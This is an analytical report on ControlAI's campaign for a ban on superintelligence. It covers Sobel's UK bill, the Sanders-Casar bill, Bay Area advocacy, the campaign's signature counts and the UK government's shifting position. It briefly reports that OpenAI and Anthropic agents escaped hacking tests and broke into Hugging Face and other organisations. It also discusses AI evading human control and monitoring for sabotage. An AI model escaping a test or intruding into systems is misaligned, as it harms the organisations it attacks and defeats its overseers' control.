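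OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping a test of their hacking abilities. Mondaq reports that a later review found they had also used credentials exposed online to enter other services. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. If a London company owned a similar hacking agent, the agent would be hard to call a superintelligence on the evidence of these attacks, because they hit private organisations and do not show that the agents involved could have defeated the British state.

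But the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it has done. A similar agent might disable part of the electricity grid before the police or the intelligence services could respond, and a prosecutor could argue that it had "circumvented" them. The company's lawyer would reply that every successful burglar circumvents the police and that Parliament cannot have meant the word so broadly. The lawyer would probably win, but a developer facing life imprisonment would want a more certain definition.

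The definition of superintelligence also does not require autonomy, although NC12 referred to systems that can act "autonomously" and the draft bill's rules on skills apply only to what an AI can do independently. A powerful hacking tool under a hostile government's complete control could therefore qualify. Such a tool might well deserve a ban, but for different reasons from the ones the campaigners give.

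The agent's owner could still be prosecuted even if the agent is not a superintelligence. The draft requires the home secretary to list hacking as a precursor skill. Once it is listed, work designed to improve that skill materially counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life. This would apply to a laboratory trying to build a better cyberweapon. It could also apply to a security firm training an agent to find holes in its clients' systems, since the same agent could break in without permission and good intentions are no defence.

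A system still in training raises a different problem. Suppose a company is halfway through training a model on computers with no outside connection, and nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. The half-trained model probably cannot defeat the police or damage national security, so it does not meet the definition. The company could still be guilty, because the crime is working towards a superintelligence, whether or not the work succeeds. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended to build one. A company that openly says it is building a superintelligence usually means a machine better than people at mental work, and could truthfully deny designing one to overpower the army. The American bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced later in September covers both kinds of system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill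 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The prosecutor would find it easier to show recklessness. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the company's work has materially improved a model's hacking, manipulation or other listed skills. An expert could establish that improvement by comparing two versions of the model during training. The prosecutor would then have to show that a reasonable developer would not have carried on in the same way. In practice, the prohibition would depend mostly on measurable skills and very little on the definition of superintelligence. This largely answers the objection that a ban would come too late, but it also means the bill would affect ordinary AI much more widely than its title suggests.

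The definition would be least useful once someone had built a superintelligence, because such a system could, by definition, render the police ineffective. A law that relied on them to stop it from operating might then achieve nothing, so the offences of deploying and operating a superintelligence are useful mainly as a deterrent.

### The speech, the refusal and the letter

Sobel introduced his bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion after Treasury questions, an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and ministerial statements on Israel and online safety. According to Pinsent Masons, he told MPs that "no company, government or individual" knew how to keep a superintelligence under control, and compared one built in Britain to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". His appeal to "take back control" borrowed the slogan of the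 campaign to leave the European Union, perhaps to reach MPs who cared about sovereignty but had no interest in AI.

The government had refused its support before Sobel spoke. Earlier that day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. This went slightly further than Lloyd had in January, when she would not discuss possible legislation. However, exploring measures does not commit the government to a deadline, and the measures might have little to do with superintelligence.

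Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, asking him to reverse the government's announced decision and support the bill. In the letter, which ControlAI published, they also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Sobel had called in July for AI safety to be part of that presidency. According to Stan, the signatories hoped for "a coalition of the willing", which would not need every country to join at the start. The signatories included Foster and Goldsmith, who had both spoken in the January debates.

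The G20 request was the easier one for Burnham to accept, because he could raise the subject with other leaders without changing British law. A paragraph in a communiqué could also have satisfied it easily. By the time Stan reported on the letter on 15 September, the government's position on the bill had not changed.

### The second reading on 13 November

Parliament set the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills, the first of which, on homes and planning, was scheduled for 9.30 am. Thirteen of the 28 belonged to the Conservative MP for Christchurch, and five of those were ahead of Sobel's, including bills on tax reliefs, bailiffs and the Bank of England's inflation targets.

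The House has about five hours for such bills on a Friday, and a single contested bill can take up most of that time. Sobel's bill was twelfth in line, so it had almost no chance of a debate. Parliament compiled the calendar before the sitting, so it does not record whether somebody objected to the bill or Sobel postponed it. Either would have been normal for a bill that the government opposed.

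## How the London tactics differ from Bay Area advocacy

California's law on the most powerful AI models was more than a year old when Sobel's bill reached the Friday list. Advocates in the San Francisco Bay Area, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had helped pass the law by asking for much less than a ban. Other Bay Area advocates want to prohibit superintelligence, as ControlAI does, and police have arrested some of them for blocking doorways.

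### Bills, books and blockades

The Californian effort began with SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the model down. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The bill targeted "critical harms", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, which a court could recognise more easily than superintelligence.

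OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The state legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener then introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with Anthropic's support. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistle-blowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the 10 per cent of turnover in ControlAI's draft. The law gives nobody the power to stop a training run. In September 2026 Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

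The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has no interest in such compromises. It spent about two decades on the theory of how to control a superintelligence, decided that researchers would not finish in time, and turned in 2024 to persuading governments and the public to stop its development. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its researchers also wrote the detailed 2025 scheme for enforcing an international ban. MIRI's aim is almost the same as ControlAI's, but it is best known for its arguments and treaty designs, whereas ControlAI is best known for holding meetings and gathering signatures.

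Stop AI, which Guido Reichstadter helped to found before his hunger strike, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and several have faced trial for it. They hoped to present the danger of extinction to a jury. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage, which brought the case more attention than the blockades had. ControlAI could hardly use such tactics, since its advisers depend on politicians' offices letting them in.

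The AI company employees who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 have a kind of influence that ControlAI's staff lack, because they know unreleased models first-hand and their employers would struggle to replace many of them at once. They also have salaries and shares to lose. Their letter concerned the pace of development, which Amodei also addressed in his essay two months later.

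Funding separates London from the Bay Area less clearly. Much of the Bay Area's safety work has depended on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, but so did Jaan Tallinn, ControlAI's best-known backer, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. A commentator quoted in Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) points out Tallinn's investment and finds it suspicious. The investment is at least awkward for a campaign that criticises closeness to AI companies, though a ban on superintelligence would probably wipe out much of the value of Tallinn's shares.

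### The quarrel over candour

In October 2023, the month ControlAI began work, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused people in AI safety of privately believing that the AI race should stop while publicly supporting milder measures, such as responsible scaling policies. These people thought a halt was too radical to mention, but Leahy and Alfour replied that it would keep looking radical as long as the experts who wanted one kept quiet.

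They also distrusted attempts to influence AI companies from the inside, which had a long history by then. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, and the following year OpenAI started the present commercial race with ChatGPT. He may have made private decisions safer in ways outsiders can't see, but he did not prevent the race.

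In *The Spectre Haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour, who describes himself as the originator of the Direct Institutional Plan, argues that most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. He says policy groups act as if politicians already knew this and needed skilful persuasion, so they worry too much about looking respectable. Some experts had advised ControlAI to talk about current problems instead of extinction. His main evidence against this advice is the list of British signatories.

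That list refutes the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen. But ControlAI had followed something like the experts' advice when it campaigned on deepfakes, and its British campaign statement does not call for a ban. Although ControlAI is open about its aim, it too has found milder requests useful.

Karnofsky had answered the earlier charge within days, in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that he would pause AI development if the decision were his, and that he was glad some people were demanding a pause, but he did not think everyone should. He saw responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people who disagreed about the danger could accept, and that might lead to stronger rules later. Karnofsky had disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined the company. His argument may be correct regardless, but his ties to Anthropic are a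 good example of the closeness to AI companies that worries the London campaigners.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley, makes a different case for access in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that is in a hurry and does not take the danger seriously, but has about ten employees who do. They might still persuade it to adopt precautions that take little effort, such as monitoring its AI for sabotage, if outside researchers had already worked out which ones were effective. These precautions would be useful if a ban failed, but ControlAI and MIRI expect that a superintelligence could defeat them.

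Access can also produce evidence that helps people who want a ban. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's progress in November 2026. According to Reason, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This speedup is one of the better arguments for forbidding AI to improve AI, and ControlAI could not have measured it from London. But unless the law requires cooperation, a company can stop working with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

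### Place and conviction

Some of the differences come from what the nearest legislature can do. California can regulate the companies headquartered there but cannot negotiate a treaty, so advocates in Sacramento have little reason to ask for a worldwide prohibition. Britain has little power over the Californian companies but can negotiate with other governments.

Local employment also affects how politicians respond to AI campaigns. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, a threat that any governor of the state has to consider. Britain has Google DeepMind and a growing number of American offices, but hardly any MPs represent constituencies where AI laboratories are among the main employers, so a backbencher can sign a statement about extinction without hearing complaints from local workers. Ministers, who want investment for the whole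 country, have more to lose and have been much harder to persuade.

Party discipline also shapes what advocates do. In California, a single senator can win a majority for a good bill, as Wiener did twice, so advocates negotiate the text with anyone who might block it, including the companies. This gives them a strong incentive to soften their demands. A British backbencher's bill normally fails without ministers' help, however well its sponsor negotiates. Campaigners in London therefore collect supporters' names to put pressure on ministers, and they can ask for something drastic because nobody expects the bill to pass as written.

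Bay Area advocates may also become less able to work through state law. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft federal law that would bar states from "targeting artificial intelligence model development", as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, but could not require tests before a model's release. If Congress passed such a law, Californian advocates would have to work in Washington, where ControlAI already operates.

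None of this explains why MIRI, which is surrounded by AI companies, still wants them to stop. Soares even makes ControlAI's argument about candour in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). It also doesn't explain why some Londoners, such as Apollo Research and AISI, prefer to work with the companies. These groups disagree about whether a superintelligence can be controlled. People who think researchers can learn to control one see published safety plans and outside testing as progress towards that, while people who are sure they can't, at least in time, see the same measures as paperwork that won't prevent a disaster.

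### Taking the method abroad

If ControlAI's success depended on British politics, its method should work badly in other countries. Lgonza's staff and meeting numbers for two of them, up to May 2026, allow a rough comparison with Britain.

| Country | Advisers | Briefings | Period | Average per adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 3 | more than 160 meetings | 16 months | 3 meetings a month |
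| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers | about 9 months | 11 lawmakers a month |
| United States | about 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices | about 9 months | 8 offices a month |

The method of getting meetings clearly works outside Britain too. The British average is low partly because two advisers usually attend each briefing and they also worked on amendments and a bill. Even so, the Canadian figure is remarkable for one person. ControlAI says that person, Samuel Buteau, briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026 alone. He is an AI researcher who used to work with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, a Montreal institute.

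Leahy runs the US operation. ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff", but Lgonza's figures show that few of them were elected. Members of Congress have much larger staffs than MPs do, and an adviser who knows the subject often decides whether the member hears about it. A briefing at Westminster usually goes directly to an MP who can sign, while reaching a member of Congress may take several meetings.

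ControlAI also relies more on the public in America. It says citizens there have sent more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. It calls itself strictly non-partisan. It does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they do not deal with the extinction risk from superintelligence. Many American critics of AI, by contrast, object to data centres' demand for water and electricity.

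### Canada and Germany

ControlAI's Canadian campaign began in June 2026 with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, a few days before the government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The statement they signed goes much further than the British one. It defines superintelligence in the same terms as the amendment on shutting down data centres and calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development. A Canadian signature is therefore evidence of support for a prohibition. However, the statement does not ask Canada to pass its own ban, which makes it easier to sign for lawmakers who worry about Canadian companies.

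Most of the support came when Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025. ControlAI's list names 12 other people, including four Conservative MPs and two former Liberal cabinet ministers, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. By then ControlAI had briefed more than 120 Canadian lawmakers. If all 12 had signed after a briefing, about one in ten of those briefed would have signed, compared with nearly one in two in Britain. Some of the Bloc's MPs had probably attended briefings too, which would make the true rate higher. But the gap suggests that fewer lawmakers sign when ControlAI asks for a prohibition, and that in a parliament with strict party discipline, persuading a party's leaders can achieve more than months of individual meetings.

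ControlAI has been more successful in getting a hearing. Its staff have testified to two Senate committees and two House of Commons committees in Canada. Senate records show Leahy answering questions by video in April 2026 alongside Emily Laidlaw, a law professor. ControlAI says its work led to a series of hearings, where Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also testified. The witness list shows that the London and Berkeley groups can support each other in practice, though the committees could have called such well-known witnesses without ControlAI's help.

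Canadian ministers have avoided backing a ban. When asked in September 2026 whether AI posed an existential risk, AI minister Evan Solomon said only that the government took all risks seriously, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). He pointed to the national strategy's $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute. The same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global body for "technology stability". Company heads were divided. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called a 10 per cent chance of extinction a "gut vibe check" and accused Silicon Valley companies of trying to write rules that would keep others out.

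The German campaign had barely started by the spring of 2026. ControlAI said in March that its combined count of lawmakers in Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, and Buteau's February meetings would account for most of that increase. An April version of the German statement had one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag. In it, ControlAI still asked for Canada, rather than Germany, to negotiate the treaty and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. ControlAI can copy a campaign quickly, but German politicians might reasonably expect it to adapt the text to their country.

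### The Sanders and Casar bill

The most ambitious American proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel's speech, and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that Republicans and Democrats had sponsored a narrower measure in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems.

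The definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released first, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's chatbots arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that by 23 September a system had to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity or overthrow the American government. A system needs to meet only one of the two tests, so the bill covers AI that could seize power even if it doesn't exceed human performance across most domains, and AI that does exceed it even if it is harmless.

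The sponsors would go further than Sobel. They would pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need its approval to deploy advanced systems. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with life in ControlAI's British draft, but a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using tools such as export controls.

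Opponents attacked the plan immediately. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that a ban would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices (ITIF (2026)). As with PauseAI's proposal, this objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban.

In November, Del Schlangen made a more precise criticism in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models could already do both. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems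 that companies are using now. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

Schlangen is right about the text. ControlAI's British draft is more careful on this point, because it bans work on AI that automates AI research but only requires precautions against improvements in hacking. The sponsors might answer that they want to stop today's leading models from being developed further. That goal would justify the pause, but not imprisoning someone for possessing a copy of a model that was legal when they got it.

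The bill's public supporters include employees of the companies it would restrict, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, the Los Angeles Times reports. Some people in the industry are therefore willing to ask for more than a slower pace. Republicans controlled Congress, however, and the day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He had also ordered officials to use that word for AI in general.

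In November, Casar went on to propose a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. The full bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so the skinny bill would need new language on the issue that matters most to him.

### ControlAI's part in the American bill

ControlAI advised on the American bill, but there is no good evidence that it wrote it. Perrigo, in TIME, described the group as having written the British bill and "consulted on" the American one, a phrase quoted by Townhall and RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026). Both conservative websites also repeat a claim by Sayer Ji, a commentator on X, that the American bill "was drafted in London". Ji cites TIME, but the sentence he quotes distinguishes between writing one bill and consulting on the other.

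He also argues that the two bills share a structure: a national ban, an authority with wide discretion and a push for a treaty. ControlAI had proposed all three in *A Narrow Path*. The test of whether an AI could disempower humanity and the rules on precursors also resemble its work. But its British draft contains neither the test based on human cognitive ability nor a general pause. Sanders had also wanted to halt AI development before this, by a route that ControlAI rejects. In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presented it as a pause to ensure the safety of humanity.

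Sanders credited the bill to the "most knowledgeable scientists in our country", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. That description leaves out ControlAI, a campaign group from London, and Townhall complains that the sponsors did not disclose its role at first. Naming the outside groups they had consulted would have done the sponsors little harm and denied their opponents an easy story about foreign influence. ControlAI has an American office and has also drafted its own bill for the United States, so its interest in the subject was already public. It is not publicly known which passages of the Sanders and Casar bill came from its advice.

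## What evidence shows about political effect

TIME's reporting makes it fairly clear that ControlAI advised on an American bill. The group's effect on the British government is much harder to trace, because by late 2026 many other people were giving ministers similar warnings.

A campaign of this kind can attract attention, win politicians' public support, change the government's position or change the law, but achieving one does not guarantee the next. By the end of November 2026, Andy Burnham shared much of the campaigners' worry about losing control of AI, but his government had refused to support Sobel's bill.

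### Attention

ControlAI has made news. Its home page links to articles in TIME, The Guardian, The Times and The Washington Post, among others. TIME wrote about the group's January 2025 poll and The Guardian about its list of more than 100 politicians, stories that would not have existed without ControlAI.

The much greater coverage in the summer and autumn of 2026 had other causes. Miotti wrote that Jacob Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up" to the threat of extinction, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. His account is good evidence because, as the head of a campaign, he had every reason to credit his own group instead. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, when the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised AI at Prime Minister's Questions that September, he asked about a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld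 its latest model from AISI.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham told MPs in November it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. ControlAI had been briefing politicians for two years by then. If its briefings had driven the rise in interest, it would probably have come earlier and more gradually. But the group was ready to use the attention when it came. Its draft bill had been online since May, and Sobel introduced his version in the same week as Coxon's warning.

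### A comparison with eight campaigns

The best evidence of ControlAI's effect is the list of politicians who signed its campaign statement. In a 2026 study of the group's parliamentary outreach, lgonza and a co-author compare this record with those of eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community and disclose their ties to ControlAI, but the study is still best read as the work of sympathisers. Their figures for ControlAI came from its impact report, website and staff.

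The eight campaigns compared with ControlAI were chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. The comparison covers how many supporters each one won, how long it took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. All eight are well known and fairly successful, so they set a high standard for ControlAI. However, some recruited quite different people. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's 1,152 signatories were local councillors, and Greenpeace's 223,737 were voters. Results UK, an international development charity, counted members of informal parliamentary groups that it had worked with over 40 years.

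According to the study, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in its first year, which began in March 2011. Zero Hour, which has campaigned for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, averaged 45 a year. Lgonza concludes that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history.

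But the 87 supporters of the People's Pledge were all MPs, while ControlAI's 125 signatories included peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Lgonza says 93 of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The table repeats the comparison for MPs alone, using the study's figures for staff who worked on Parliament.

| Campaign and starting year | Request to MPs | MPs won | Period | MPs a year | Parliamentary staff | MPs a year per staff member |
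|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Support an EU referendum | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Back the Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| ControlAI (2024) | Sign the campaign statement | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | about 3 | 12 |
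| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Sign letters against net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Endorse broad environmental principles | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |

On this count ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and recruited MPs at two-fifths the rate of the People's Pledge. It also won fewer MPs per staff member than either campaign. Zero Hour's staff had a lot of unpaid help, since most of its team of about 15 were volunteers and it had more than 75,000 registered supporters. According to the study, ControlAI's briefings won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's approach did. But even with peers included, ControlAI's 31 a year falls within Zero Hour's range of 22 to 45.

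ControlAI outpaced Zero Hour mainly in the House of Lords, where it signed up about 35 peers a year, compared with Zero Hour's ten. The Lords has less power than the Commons.

The annual averages probably make ControlAI look too fast relative to the other campaigns. A campaign usually recruits the easiest people first, and ControlAI's growth slowed in 2026, so it would be fairer to compare its 16 months with Zero Hour's first 16. The Big Ask was probably also much faster than the table suggests. Its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a statement of opinion that the Commons hardly ever debates and that lapses at the end of the parliamentary session. The next session opened about 18 months after the campaign began, so the MPs probably all signed within that time. By then the government had promised a climate bill.

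Lgonza also compares ControlAI's supposed 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians with the 6.8 per cent of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. The 8.9 per cent is too high because it includes 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures, while the implied total of about 1,400 is roughly the number of MPs and peers alone. Without those 32, the share is about 6.6 per cent and ControlAI no longer leads. ControlAI's share was highest, at more than 11 per cent, in the devolved legislatures, which have the least say over AI companies.

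### How hard ControlAI's task was

Lgonza's best argument for ControlAI is that the campaign's subject was new. Parliament had set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, but lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement about extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign. So 46 MPs signing a statement that mentions extinction is more surprising than the same number supporting action on the climate. But a new subject has fewer organised opponents. An MP who backs a climate bill may contradict party policy and annoy some constituents, whereas most parties had said little about superintelligence.

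The study also understates ControlAI's advantages. According to the study, the People's Pledge had existing public support, because a poll before its launch had found 61 per cent in favour of a referendum, while ControlAI had none. But ControlAI's own 2023 poll had found almost the same level of support for a global ban. Its advisers could also quote Labour's manifesto promise.

ControlAI also asked for less than the study suggests. Lgonza cites support for specific legislation as an example of a demanding request, and rates both ControlAI's and Zero Hour's requests as "High". Zero Hour asks MPs to support a named bill, but ControlAI's campaign statement does not mention one.

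A comparison with another AI campaign would have been useful. PauseAI UK's letter to Demis Hassabis made a milder request and few MPs signed it, but its 60 signatures suggest that some politicians in 2025 were willing to sign something about AI safety without a long briefing.

Even so, ControlAI very probably caused most of the signatures on its statement, since it wrote the text and asked people to sign. Lgonza adds that Britain, where ControlAI had done most of its work, was the only country where politicians had acknowledged the risk of extinction so strongly. Canadian lawmakers did something similar in June 2026, after ControlAI had briefed them too. The study leaves open whether some signatories would have reached the same view anyway as AI became more prominent in the news.

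Lgonza recommends giving ControlAI more money, as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The study cannot support that conclusion, because it counts staff but contains no budgets, and it measures signatures, which lgonza admits are different from policy. Of the eight campaigns, lgonza credits only the Big Ask with winning a law. That campaign had signatures from 64 per cent of MPs, letters from around 200,000 people and more than 100 allied organisations. Zero Hour has the support of more than four times as many MPs as ControlAI, but its bill has not passed.

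Support can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024, when the Conservatives lost heavily. ControlAI's list covers more parties, but more than half the MPs on it are Labour.

### Access to ministers

The study found at least 530 ministerial meetings for the AI industry in official records and about one for ControlAI. The industry total covers more than 50 organisations. Divided among 50, it would be about ten meetings each, still far more than ControlAI had. Lgonza also found that the industry had 8.7 meetings at the technology department for every one with anybody else. Twelve AI organisations also paid outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three.

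The meeting records show who had the chance to persuade ministers, but not who succeeded. The study's totals are also slightly inconsistent. The industry had 314 of the department's 350 meetings, which leaves 36 for everyone else, but elsewhere the study lists 28 for non-industry groups. The records end in December 2025, so they cannot show who had access to Burnham.

Some of the people with access were already worried about advanced AI. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser on AI to Keir Starmer, told The Star in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that how fast the technology was moving compared with governments kept her up at night. With Leung as an adviser, Starmer did not need ControlAI to warn him.

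People also move between government and industry. In a letter published after the Hugging Face attack, a parliamentary committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role. He also chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds research. In the same letter, the committee asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

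### From "close attention" to a "tipping point"

In April 2025 Starmer told the Liaison Committee, made up of senior MPs who chair other committees, that it was crucial to seize the opportunities of digital government. He acknowledged the risks but wanted to balance them against "huge opportunities", according to *PM acknowledges ‘risks’ with increased use of AI in government* (Dunton, 2025). He was talking about AI in public services, not superintelligence.

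That October, Ken McCallum of MI5 gave a stronger warning about AI systems that might evade human control. According to the House of Lords Library, he chose his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scaremongering", and said he was not predicting a Hollywood film. His phrase about evading human control then appeared in a parliamentary written question in December, in Lord Fairfax's speech on 8 January and in another Lords exchange later that month, recorded by Westminster Brief. ControlAI helped Fairfax with his speech, so it probably helped spread McCallum's warning.

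The government's answers barely changed. On 17 December 2025 Kanishka Narayan replied that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". He used a similar sentence on 5 March 2026 but left out that phrase, according to Parallel Parliament. Peers had debated superintelligence twice between those answers. The debates had not strengthened the government's wording, though an official may have cut the phrase simply to shorten the sentence.

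Ministers were also still emphasising good news. When AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the government said that companies were making "huge strides" on safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The report's worrying results included that the length of some hacking tasks AI could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. In DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan praises the report for relying on "evidence, not speculation".

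The tone had begun to change by September 2026. Burnham told Davey that AI "poses risks to our national security" but might also help keep the country safe. He had already given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. The Cabinet Office said that no country could tackle the risks alone, but it promised to base policy on evidence and announced no new rules, LBC reports.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, as Starmer had 19 months earlier. He told the MPs that AI which improves itself without human direction had come much closer in recent months and that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He said humans must always keep control of AI systems. As evidence he cited a letter that he had asked AISI to publish. In it AISI warned tentatively that AI could outpace human control. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques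 would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. A year earlier the government had used AISI's work to show that safeguards were improving.

### What Burnham promised

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

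- **Control:** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to detect problems and step in.
- **Openness:** developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

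He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This gives AI more weight than it had as one department's responsibility. But the committee's task is to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, so ministers who want faster growth will have a strong case to make there. The Budget had put another £500 million towards testing AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

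The table compares these promises with what ControlAI and its supporters had asked for.

| Request | Government's position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognise that superintelligence threatens extinction | Warns that AI could outpace human control; the Downing Street text mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence |
| Use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement | Promises to put AI safety at the top of the agenda |
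| Prohibit superintelligence worldwide | Seeks four guardrails, none of which is a prohibition |
| Ban AI that improves itself autonomously | Calls it a dangerous tipping point but proposes no ban |
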